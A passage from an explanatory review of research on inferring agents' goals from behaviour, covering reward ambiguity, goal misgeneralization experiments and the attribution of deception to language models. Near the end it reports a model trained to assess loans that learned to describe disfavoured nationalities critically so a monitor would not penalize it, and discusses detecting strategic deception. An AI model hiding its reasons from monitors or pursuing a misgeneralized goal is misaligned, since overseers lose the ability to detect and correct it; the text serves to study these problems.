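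In the usual setting, an agent moves among a fixed set of states by choosing actions, and the observer knows how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. A reward function R gives each state a number. A reward that comes one step later counts for only a fraction γ as much. Let V be the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from each state if it goes on behaving as it does now. R fits the behaviour if no other action, in any state, would lead on average to states with a higher V. In symbols, for every alternative action a,

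(P_π − P_a)V ≥ 0, where V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R

Here P_π holds the probabilities of moving between states under the observed behaviour, P_a holds the probabilities under action a, and I is the identity matrix.

Many rewards satisfy this condition. If R fits, so do R doubled and R with 5 added in every state. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every action is then equally good. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. That gives a definite answer, but under the agent's real reward the alternatives may be nearly as good as what it chose.

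Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separated the harmless part of this ambiguity from the rest. Doubling every reward is harmless because it only changes the units, so the agent behaves the same way in any environment. Other ambiguities matter when the environment changes. Suppose a mouse takes the shortest path to a spot x from anywhere in a maze. It may care only about x, or it may also care somewhat about another spot, y, and pass through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. Both explanations fit every step the mouse takes in this maze, but a mouse that also cares about y might stop there in a maze where x is much further away.

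### Rewards that agree only in training

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that ambiguity about the reward is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Someone who wants to find the best behaviour in the maze where they watched the mouse can often use any reward that fits, but that reward may lead to the wrong behaviour in a different maze.

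One of their theorems shows how poorly behaviour identifies goals. Suppose half the flowers in a meadow contain nectar, and a bird visits them instead of taking something worth 0.4 elsewhere. We can infer that a visit is worth more than 0.4 to the bird on average, but not how much it values full and empty flowers separately. Each row below gives a reward function that fits this behaviour.

| Value of a full flower | Value of an empty flower | Average visit, half full | Average visit, nine in ten full |
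|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 10 | −9 | 0.5 | 8.1 |
| −10 | 11 | 0.5 | −7.9 |

In a richer meadow, the third bird would stay away. We could have chosen any number for the last column, because the two averages give two equations in two unknowns, which have a solution whenever the share of full flowers changes. Skalse and colleagues proved that in any environment where the probabilities of each action's outcomes change, the reward inferred in training may imply anything about how to act.

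The third bird is implausible because we know birds eat nectar, but we didn't learn that from these visits. The theorem also allows rewards of any size. If the bird's values had to lie between 0 and 1, the average in the richer meadow could only be between 0.1 and 0.9, which still wouldn't settle whether the bird would visit. But if the share of full flowers rose only from 50 to 51 per cent, the average could change by at most 0.01. So if rewards are limited, most predictions still hold after a small change in the environment.

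### Separating goals from errors

So far the agent has made no mistakes, but real animals, people and AI systems make them. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that inferring a reward from behaviour always requires an assumption about how the reward produces that behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what happens without such an assumption. They describe an agent as a reward paired with a planner, whatever procedure turns the reward into behaviour, including all the agent's biases and mistakes.

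Any reward at all can then explain any behaviour, if we pair it with a suitable planner. Take a blue jay that chooses two food pellets now over four pellets later, and so ends up with less food. We might say that

- it wants as much food as possible but ignores part of the waiting time;
- it wants to do exactly what it does, and does it perfectly;
- it wants nothing, and follows a fixed habit;
- it wants the opposite of whatever we first supposed, and always picks what is worst by its own standard.

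Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the silly ones, if complexity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces a chess engine's moves contains its goal, winning, and a search procedure. Adding a line or two turns this into an engine whose goal is to lose and which searches for the worst move for that goal. Explaining the moves as habit, or as a love of making exactly those moves, also needs only the behaviour itself and a few extra lines. For people, a sensible explanation also has to specify which choices are errors and how large each error is. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that this makes it longer than the silly ones, but they offered this step as a conjecture.

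Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion matters most to someone who wants to help the agent. If an assistant knows only how a person behaves, then for any action it takes, some reward consistent with that behaviour makes the result at least half as bad as it could be. Someone who only wants to predict the person is better off. The engine that tries to win and the engine that tries to lose but is bad at it make the same moves in every position, so an observer can predict those moves without knowing which engine is playing. The short-sighted jay and the jay with a fixed habit, however, could behave differently as soon as the delays change. Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the observer already knew what the person would do in every state, but people who study animals or AI systems seldom know this about their subjects.

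A biologist whose foraging model has failed faces a similar choice between changing the currency, which corresponds to the reward, and changing a constraint, which corresponds to the planner. The jay may be maximizing its long-run food supply but be unable to perceive the interval after a meal. Or its currency may be food per second up to the next meal, with no such constraint. These descriptions predict the same choices until someone removes the constraint, for example by using a light to make the interval easy to follow. The jay should then become more patient if the first description is right, but not if the second is.

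Unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, biologists can use natural selection as a reason, independent of the jay's choices, to think that its behaviour generally helps it to survive. This rules out a jay that wants to starve, but it doesn't settle whether to change the currency or the constraint. It also doesn't work well for people. Armstrong and Mindermann considered treating human biases as the best use of limited brainpower in ancestral environments, but thought this would be extremely hard in practice and would wrongly assume that people's goal is evolutionary fitness.

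Developers of an AI system know what they rewarded, which helps them in the same limited way. If a system trained to write computer programs produces one that passes the customer's tests and then crashes, it may have made a mistake while trying to write a working program, or it may have been trying only to pass the tests, as it did. Developers can't tell which from what they rewarded in training.

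### A known goal and unknown beliefs

We may be unable to predict a system's behaviour even if we know its goal and that it pursues the goal without error. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) starts from Dennett's idea that we can predict things by treating them as if they had beliefs and goals. Its example is a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. A bear that hibernated as if it believed that short days make food scarce would enter its den at about the same time of year. In an unusually warm December the two bears might behave differently, although both act as if they want to avoid starving.

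Bellot and colleagues make this precise with four strong assumptions. The system acts as if it had a model of what causes what. It chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to that model, where utility is a score between 0 and 1 that the observer can also see. The system is "grounded", meaning its model gives the right probability for everything that can follow from each decision in training. The observer knows these probabilities too, and the system knows what will be different in deployment.

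They call a system weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Weak predictability would often be enough for safety, provided the observer can rule out the dangerous decision.

In the medical example, an AI system chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Its utility Y is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise. Y also depends on Z, a variable describing the patient's blood pressure. There are five equally common types of patient, but neither the system nor the observer can tell which type a patient is. In deployment, every patient also takes a second drug that fixes Z at 1. The table gives Y under treatment 0 and then under treatment 1. It shows these values first in training, and then with Z fixed, according to two models that the system might have.

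| Patient type | Z in training | Y in training (0, 1) | First model, Z fixed at 1 (0, 1) | Second model, Z fixed at 1 (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| B | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| C | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| D | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| E | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Both models fit the training data exactly, so a system with either one would prefer treatment 1 in training, by 0.6 to 0.4. Once Z is fixed at 1, a system with the first model expects 0.8 from treatment 1 and 0.2 from treatment 0, so it chooses treatment 1. A system with the second model expects 0.4 from treatment 1 and 0.8 from treatment 0, so it switches to treatment 0. The observer knows that either system has the goal of the patient doing well, so the uncertainty comes entirely from what the system believes.

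The second drug changes patients of types B, C and E, and nobody saw what happens to them when Z is 1. The training data seem to favour treatment 1 strongly because treatment 1 always worked among patients whose Z was already 1 (types A and D), while treatment 0 worked half the time. But the second drug makes no difference to those patients.

Theorem 1 in the paper turns this into a test. Call the treatments d and e, and let z be the value at which the second drug fixes Z. The observer can rule out e if, for some d,

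P(z | d) × E(Y | d, z) > P(z | e) × E(Y | e, z) + 1 − P(z | e)

P(z | d) is the share of training patients with Z = z under treatment d, and E(Y | d, z) is their average outcome. The left side is the worst that d could do once Z is fixed, assuming d fails for everyone whose Z has changed. The right side is the best that e could do, assuming e works for all of them. If the left side is larger, no model consistent with the training data could lead the system to choose e. Otherwise, some such model makes e at least as good as d.

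In the example, ruling out treatment 0 would require 0.4 × 1 to exceed 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6, but it falls short by 0.4. Ruling out treatment 1 would require 0.4 × 0.5 to exceed 0.4 × 1 + 0.6, but it falls short by 0.8. The system might therefore believe that treatment 1 is better by as much as 0.8 or worse by as much as 0.4.

When the system also sees other facts c about a patient, such as age, the test becomes

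P(c, z | d) × E(Y | d, c, z) / [P(c, z | d) + 1 − P(z | d)] > [P(c, z | e) × E(Y | e, c, z) + 1 − P(z | e)] / [P(c, z | e) + 1 − P(z | e)]

The new denominators allow for c depending on Z, in which case patients whose Z has changed may now show c as well.

The theorem concerns what an observer can prove, so it counts every model that fits the data as possible, regardless of how likely it is. A doctor who knew only the training results would probably bet on treatment 1, and if training tends to produce simple models, the doctor might usually be right. But the bet would depend on an assumption about how the system learns, and that assumption doesn't follow from the system's behaviour in training.

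Several of the theorem's assumptions make the observer's task easier, and Bellot and colleagues worked out what happens without some of them. If the system's probabilities may be off by a total of 0.1, the two shortfalls grow from 0.4 and 0.8 to 0.55 and 0.88. If the system instead pursues its own measure of health, and that measure agrees with the measured outcome at least 90 per cent of the time when the patient does well, the shortfalls could be as large as 0.64 and 0.82. The observer learns nothing if the two measures are unconnected, or if the goal is known but the system is told only that something about blood pressure will change, and not what.

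Assuming that the system knows about the change makes its behaviour harder to predict. A system that didn't know about the second drug would carry on choosing treatment 1, as anyone could have predicted. Mayflies are predictable on roads for the same reason, since they don't work out what asphalt implies for their eggs. A system that reasons about its new circumstances may cope with them much better, but an observer has to know how it reasons to predict what it will do.

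### Two goals that earn the same reward

In the medical example the observer knew the goal. In practice, developers know the reward they gave but can't be sure that the system's goal is the same. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same behaviour is best for both under all the conditions used in training (goal-environment ambiguity). For example, a game whose coin always lies against the far wall is ambiguous between reaching the coin and reaching the wall.

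Suppose that training can produce any system that does as well as possible in training, without favouring one over another. Suppose also that the training environment doesn't distinguish the intended goal from another goal that would lead to very different results elsewhere. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may then produce a system that competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions. This is called goal misgeneralization. Their definition requires the system to remain capable, so one that merely becomes confused in a new environment doesn't count.

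Their main concern is whether developers can train an AI system to report honestly what it knows, including things people can't check. For instance, a company might use an engineer's verdicts to train a system to say whether code is correct. If the engineer is right about every piece of code used in training, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" earn the same reward. The two rules give different answers when code has flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice.

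Mistakes in the verdicts favour systems that imitate the engineer over systems that tell the truth. Suppose the engineer wrongly approves 2 per cent of the training code because he misses the same kind of flaw each time. A system that tells the truth then agrees with him 98 per cent of the time, while one that imitates him can agree every time. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a system can learn the pattern of the mistakes, any system that does as well as possible will imitate the evaluator. When the verdicts are perfect, they prove only that such a system may imitate the evaluator.

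The argument's weak point is its assumption that training is equally likely to produce any system that does well. Real training methods find some solutions more easily than others, and telling the truth about code might be easier or harder to learn than imitating a particular engineer. Without that assumption, the behaviour still fits more than one goal, but we no longer know that training could produce the wrong one. We need experiments to find out which goals training tends to produce.

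### What makes behaviour predictable again

Bellot and colleagues' test is easier to pass when the new condition was common in training. Suppose a share p of training patients had Z = 1 under either treatment, and treatment 1 did better among them by g on average. The test then reduces to pg > 1 − p, or p > 1/(1 + g).

| Advantage of treatment 1 where Z = 1 (g) | Share of training patients who must have Z = 1 |
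|---|---|
| 1.0 | More than 50% |
| 0.5 | More than 67% |
| 0.1 | More than 91% |

In the medical example, g was 0.5 and only 40 per cent of patients had Z = 1. Even if treatment 1 had always worked for them and treatment 0 never had, that share would have been too small for a guarantee. The threshold is demanding, but it fits the ordinary expectation that a system will go on behaving as before in conditions it has met often.

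Changing a condition deliberately is much more informative than waiting for it to occur. If developers used the second drug to fix Z at 1 in the training patients, a grounded system would have an accurate model of how well each treatment works for such patients, and the observer could predict its choice. Bellot and colleagues also show that training in several such environments narrows the range of possible models, even when none of the environments matches deployment exactly.

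Amin and Singh proved a similar result about goals, for an observer who can place an agent in any environment and see what it does there. To find the agent's favourite state, the observer pairs up the states and lets the agent choose within each pair, then repeats this with the chosen states, so each experiment eliminates half of them. The observer finds the least favourite in the same way. The agent then chooses between each other state and a gamble between the best and the worst. If it prefers a state to a 50 per cent chance of the best but not to a 75 per cent chance, that state's value lies between 0.5 and 0.75 on a scale from worst to best, and further gambles narrow the range. With 100 states, about 21 experiments are enough to find every value to within 0.01, because each experiment can test many states at once.

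The same approach can distinguish between the two explanations of the mouse's behaviour. Suppose x is eleven steps away and y is four, and the mouse goes to y and stays there. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a fifth, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent, as much as x. Real experimenters can't make every conceivable environment, but they can move walls. Amin and Singh simulated such experiments with 10-by-10 mazes in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The best of the methods that used a single maze still misjudged some square by more than 5. Choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining possible sets of rewards as possible was an effective way to find the right one.

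*Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that when an agent's choices are partly random, watching it in two sufficiently different environments can be enough to recover its reward, apart from a constant added everywhere.

Popular Science's *Bumblebees carbo-load on the fly* describes tests in which bees could drink from horizontal flowers or from vertical ones, which were harder to get at. The bees drank almost exclusively from the vertical flowers when their nectar was much sweeter, but fed from the horizontal ones when it was only slightly sweeter. The extra sweetness needed to make a bee switch to the vertical flowers therefore lies somewhere between those two differences, and a test with a single pair of flowers could not have set both limits. The tests don't show whether the bees were saving time or energy, since the vertical flowers took more of both.

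Amin and Singh's method assumes an agent that wants the same things in every environment, knows how each one works and never makes a mistake. Animals often break all three conditions. Starlings' preferences shift with their energy reserves, and jays take small rewards that leave them with less food. *Buzz, Choose, Forget* (2025) reports that even within one species, some bees learn to use a cue that indicates which of two maze arms holds a reward, while others don't. It criticizes earlier models for treating all bees as alike.

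Because of these conditions, the method doesn't overturn the other results. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can watch an agent in any number of environments and still not separate its goals from its errors, and Bellot and colleagues' observer doesn't know what the system believes about a new environment. Amin and Singh assume that neither problem arises. Their result is still useful where those assumptions are roughly true, for example with a simple agent in a maze it has had time to learn.

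Developers have some advantages over biologists. They can run identical copies of a system in thousands of environments, whereas the animals in an experiment may differ in how hungry they are. To find out whether a system tells the truth about code or imitates the engineer, developers could plant flaws that the engineer would miss and check whether the system reports them. If it does, they can reject the idea that it only imitates the engineer. But they can only plant flaws that somebody knows how to make, and the system may behave differently when it meets one that nobody has thought of.

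## Experiments on trained agents in changed environments

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* to show that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when it is rewarded correctly. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels and rewarded it only for reaching the coin, which was always against the wall at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

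The goals "get the coin" and "run to the right" led to the same reward in every training level. According to the theorems on ambiguous goals, training may then produce an agent with the wrong goal, and it did in this experiment.

Langosco and colleagues found something similar in a maze where an agent used keys to open chests. Each chest used up one key, and the agent earned a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the corner of the screen where the keys it already had were displayed.

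### Wrong goal or lost competence

An agent that does badly in new levels may simply have lost its skill, so Langosco and colleagues counted two kinds of failure separately. They called it a capability failure when the CoinRun agent died or got stuck, and goal misgeneralization when it missed the coin but reached the end of the level.

Successes can also mislead, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may just have been better at avoiding monsters and lava.

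Making the coin invisible tests more directly whether the agent responds to it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that the agent earned almost the same reward whether or not it could see the coin. But Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so it may not have been completely indifferent to the coin.

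Shah and colleagues also gave a general definition of goal misgeneralization. They provisionally count a system as capable of a task if a little extra tuning would make it do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does well at that goal without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system in a new setting is capable of achieving the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal instead. The definition requires only that the system behave as if it had a goal, not that it represent or want anything.

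One of their examples shows why competence can make a failure worse. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow this partner. The researchers then gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it from one penalty to the next, even though it could observe the rewards it was getting, and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down instead, it got stuck.

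Even when an agent is clearly competent, it may be unclear which wrong goal describes its behavior. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, not just running right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting it pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and went through and kept going every time.

The agent had two parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated how much reward would follow. The critic's estimates were highest beside the end wall and did not clearly change when a coin was visible. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would therefore have expected the agent to stop at the wall. An internal state that looks like a goal may not predict what the system will do, even when that state helped to train the behaviour.

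Langosco and colleagues also formally tested whether behaviour is directed at a goal at all. Their test compares how well a path fits an agent heading for a destination with how well it fits a device that reacts to what is directly in front of it. The probability that the path came from an agent was above 99.9 per cent for a path leading efficiently to the wrong place, and about 7 per cent for a path that wandered at random. But the researchers constructed these paths themselves, on a small grid, and acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

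### Changing what agents meet in training

A little variety in training can be enough to prevent the mistake. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the CoinRun agent went for the coin much more reliably. Shah and colleagues placed it anywhere in the last fifth of each level, and their agent went to coins anywhere in the level.

Other tasks needed more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and the mouse later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Placing the cheese randomly in a small region around the corner during training helped, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

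An agent's success can also create conditions it did not meet in training. In another game from Shah and colleagues, an agent earned a point for each apple and lost one when a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed any monster that ran into them. The researchers trained it in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and then let it play for 200 steps. It often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained in episodes of 100 steps had met situations without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained in episodes of 200.

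Continued learning doesn't necessarily prevent this. Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster was always better. Once it became skilled, it usually cut down every tree, and it learned to leave some standing only after a long period with almost no reward. In a version where trees could not grow back once they were all gone, the agent destroyed them permanently.

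### Searching for the levels that matter

Somebody has to realize that the coin's position matters before deciding to vary it. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied a training method that automatically looks for levels where the position matters.

Suppose a mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese, which is in the corner in 99 per cent of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner earns an average of about 0.99, while one that always goes to the cheese earns 1. Training that stops when the mouse is within 0.02 of the best possible average could produce either mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that ordinary training can produce an agent with the wrong goal if the share of levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates.

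Minimax regret training instead measures an agent's regret, which is the best possible score in a level minus the agent's score. The corner mouse has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and a regret of 1 when the cheese is somewhere else within reach. A second program, the adversary, selects the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. The corner mouse would therefore train on levels where going to the corner fails.

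Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent's maximum regret is within a given margin of the lowest achievable, its score on any mix of levels it meets later is within the same margin of the best possible. The proof requires that the adversary could have chosen those levels, that it finds the worst levels, and that the agent can see everything relevant about the level it is in.

Some levels are impossible, for example because walls surround the cheese. Regret is zero in these levels, even though the agent scores low, because no mouse could do better. When the researchers tried the seemingly simpler method of having the adversary look for low scores, about 80 per cent of the levels it chose in the corner task were impossible, and the agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels.

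Researchers compared ordinary and minimax regret training on three tasks, varying the share of available levels that distinguished the right goal from the wrong one. With ordinary training, agents learned the wrong goal in the corner task and in a version of keys and chests unless about 10 per cent of levels distinguished the two goals. In a task where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1 per cent was enough. These figures suggest that the 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun is specific to that game.

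In the corner task, every version of minimax regret training worked when 1 per cent of levels distinguished the goals, and some versions worked with fewer. The most successful version made small changes to high-regret levels to produce more of them, and had access to the best possible score in each level. It worked in all three tasks even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. It failed when no levels did, unless the researchers allowed changes that could create such levels.

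Developers seldom know the best possible score. When the adversary instead used the best score the agent had achieved so far, the same method did worse on keys and chests than ordinary training. An agent is unlikely to do very well by luck in a level with few chests, so its best score there was too low an estimate of the best possible score, which made its regret look small.

To check that the failing agents had the wrong goal, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also scored them on that goal. The agents did well in ordinary levels. In levels that distinguished the wrong goal from the intended one, they reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use. Training for longer helped less than choosing better levels. In the dish task, when distinguishing levels were rarest, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training were less effective than 200 million steps of most versions of minimax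 regret training, though each minimax regret step took about twice as long.

The method also requires the reward to be correct in the rare levels. If a company rewards programs for passing tests that have gaps, a broken program that passes produces zero regret, so the adversary is not rewarded for finding such cases.

The dish task suggests that how conspicuous an object is in an agent's input can affect which goal the agent learns. The mouse's input was a stack of grids, six of which marked the position of the dish and only one the position of the cheese. When the researchers marked the dish on only one grid and left the reward unchanged, even ordinary training avoided the wrong goal fairly well with very few levels that distinguished the two goals.

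### What maze agents prefer

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how features and training history shape what an agent pursues. They trained agents to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes that changed every episode. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step.

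Three colours and four shapes gave twelve possible goals, and Brown and Young trained one agent on each. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a second goal, one for each of the eight red or black objects. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in total.

Brown and Young tested these agents outside training by putting them in mazes with two objects. The researchers added a new colour and two new shapes, for a total of 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran each agent for 100 episodes with each pair and recorded which object, if either, it reached first.

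An agent trained to find one object might have behaved erratically when it saw two. To test for this, Brown and Young used the Elo system, which ranks chess players, to give each object a single score for each agent. Such scores can describe an agent only if its choices are consistent with one another. For example, if it chooses A over B three times in four (odds of 3 to 1) and B over C two times in three (2 to 1), it should choose A over C with odds of 6 to 1, or about 86 per cent of the time.

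They calculated the scores from three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in each of the rest. Excluding near ties, these predictions were correct for an average of 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. The average covers almost 300 agents, including others that Brown and Young trained with a second, worthless object in the maze.

So an as-if model can work well outside training, even though nothing in training had rewarded the agents for making consistent choices within unfamiliar pairs. However, the scores came from watching the same agent with the same objects in other pairs, so the 89.73 per cent doesn't measure how well one could predict its response to an untested object. Agents also ignored most objects, and in those cases the scores mainly describe what an agent would not pursue.

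An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses of other colours to red objects of other shapes. An agent trained on a red diamond mostly chose red objects of other shapes over diamonds of other colours. The reward alone would not have revealed these preferences. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest influence, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest.

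Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the first could prevent the agent from learning about the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to favour red even more strongly, but it favoured crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

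This resembles blocking, an effect in animal learning. An animal that already expects food when it hears a tone learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone, because the food is no surprise. Likewise, an agent that already goes to red things will find the red cross without relying much on its shape. Some of Brown and Young's agents showed no drop in performance when their goal changed, because they were already pursuing a feature of the new goal.

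### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young turned these observations into a method for predicting an agent's preferences from its training, which they call latent policy gradients. "Latent" refers to a few hidden quantities that stand in for the 4.8 million adjustable numbers in the agent's network. The method gives each colour and shape a value and adds the two to get the value v of an object. An agent alone with that object reaches it with probability

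eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ)

The method then simulates training on these values. In each stage, the value of the goal rises towards a fixed target V, and the goal's colour and shape share the increase according to how strongly agents respond to each. If we ignore the influence that features have on one another, and let k stand for the strength of a feature, the colour gains

(V − v) × k(colour) / [k(colour) + k(shape)]

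and the shape gains the rest. The strengths that Brown and Young estimated were about 9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. The table applies the simplified formula to these numbers, with all values starting at zero and a target of 100. The last column gives the choice between a blue cross and a red ring for an agent that has never trained on blue objects or rings.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond | Blue cross or red ring? |
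|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 33 | 67 | 0 | Blue cross |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 71 | 29 | 44 | Red ring |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 71 | 67 | 29 | Nearly even |

The agents in the top two rows both finish training on the red cross, with the same reward, but they make opposite choices. In the second row, the red cross already has a value of 56 when the second stage begins, because it is red. That leaves only 44 points to gain, and the cross shape gets two-thirds of them.

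The formula also accounts for the persistence of the old goal. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross starts the second stage with no value for red or crosses, so those values rise as if the first stage had never happened. Nothing lowers the values of blue and diamond, so the old goal ends up worth as much as the new one.

The full method lets training on one feature raise or lower the value of another. It uses 57 numbers, which Brown and Young estimated once and applied to all 298 agents. The next table compares how often the full method and two simpler versions correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often, again leaving out near ties. The middle column covers all episodes, and the right-hand column covers only those in which the agent reached an object.

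| Information used | All episodes | Episodes in which the agent reached an object |
|---|---|---|
| All training stages, in order | 87.71% | 79.03% |
| All training stages, ignoring order | 87.10% | 78.58% |
| Last stage only | 77.28% | 71.69% |

The 79.03 per cent is probably the fairer figure to compare with the 89.73 per cent for Elo scores, because both are for predicting a choice between two objects. Watching the agent gives better predictions than knowing its training history, but the history gives fairly good ones before anyone has tested the agent. Knowing the earlier goal clearly improves predictions, while knowing the order adds little on average, even though order matters a great deal for some pairs of goals that share a feature.

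These percentages come from the same agents that Brown and Young used to estimate the 57 numbers, which could make the method look better than it is. The effect seems to be small. The method's error was 0.151 on the agents used to fit it and 0.153 on agents held back, compared with 0.368 for random guessing. The method also did reasonably well when Brown and Young estimated the numbers from agents with one stage of training and predicted those with two. The error was then 0.185, about half that of random guessing.

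Training history was useful only because Brown and Young had already tested many similar agents. Without those tests, they could not have known that crosses count for twice as much as red. Someone with a single agent and a description of its reward could not tell whether it had learned "go to crosses" or "go to red things" without testing it on a blue cross and a red ring.

### From mazes to larger systems

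It is unclear how widely the strengths apply, even within mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young used one type of network and one training method, trained each agent only once, and gave none of them more than two stages. They attribute the general advantage of shape to the type of network, which other researchers had found to favour shape. But Langosco and colleagues also used a network of that broad type. The strengths may depend on the particular shapes and colours, since Brown and Young's agents favoured shape after training on a red cross and colour after training on a red diamond.

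These experiments also can't show how common goal misgeneralization is. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to produce it. They suggest measuring how often it occurs when researchers change features that stayed fixed throughout training.

Brown and Young could test every pair because their mazes contained only 24 objects, each with one colour and one shape. They could also assume that an object's value was the sum of its features' values, though they warn that this assumption may fail where goals have a more complicated structure. For a system that writes programs or answers questions, nobody has a complete list of the features that might matter, let alone how much each one matters.

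## Attributing goals to language models

Developers first train a language model to continue text, using an enormous amount of it, and then train it further, partly by reward, to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Goals are harder to attribute to such a system than to an animal.

Someone watching an animal starts with a good idea of what it wants, such as food and safety from predators. We have no comparable list of basic drives for a language model, which doesn't need to eat and has learned from the writing of people with many different goals.

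In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) compare language models with animals and argue that it is hard to attribute beliefs and intentions to the models, particularly in simple conversations. Their concern is strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve some outcome. Much deception in nature isn't strategic. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden, may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining in the same way when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned a habit.

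The same doubt arises over a language model that other researchers trained to assess loan applications. One copy of the model summarized each application, and another read the summary and made the decision. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalized summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned to hide its reasons from the monitor, or it may have acquired a reflex to write that way. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a reflex, because the task was so narrow, but they think finding out would take further investigation. One experiment would be to tell the model that the monitor is off. If the model had been hiding its reasons, it might start to mention nationality, but if it had only a reflex, it would keep writing the same kind of summary.

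Researchers who want examples of deception often put a language model in a fictional scenario that encourages deception, and the model may be playing a character without intending to mislead anyone. A prompt can also change what the model treats as true, so a model that contradicts something it wrote elsewhere may have been honest both times.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) warns that people who study scheming by AI systems could repeat the mistakes of ape-language research, including its reliance on anecdotes. Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned some sign language, once signed "water" and then "bird" near a swan. Some people thought she had invented a name for the swan, but she may have named the water and then the bird. The danger is greater with AI because researchers have many more outputs to choose from. If a model writes something sinister once in a thousand runs,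 a researcher with 10,000 transcripts will have about ten examples to quote. To show that the model has a sinister goal, the researcher would also need to show that such remarks are more common when they would serve that goal.

### Looking for a goal inside a model

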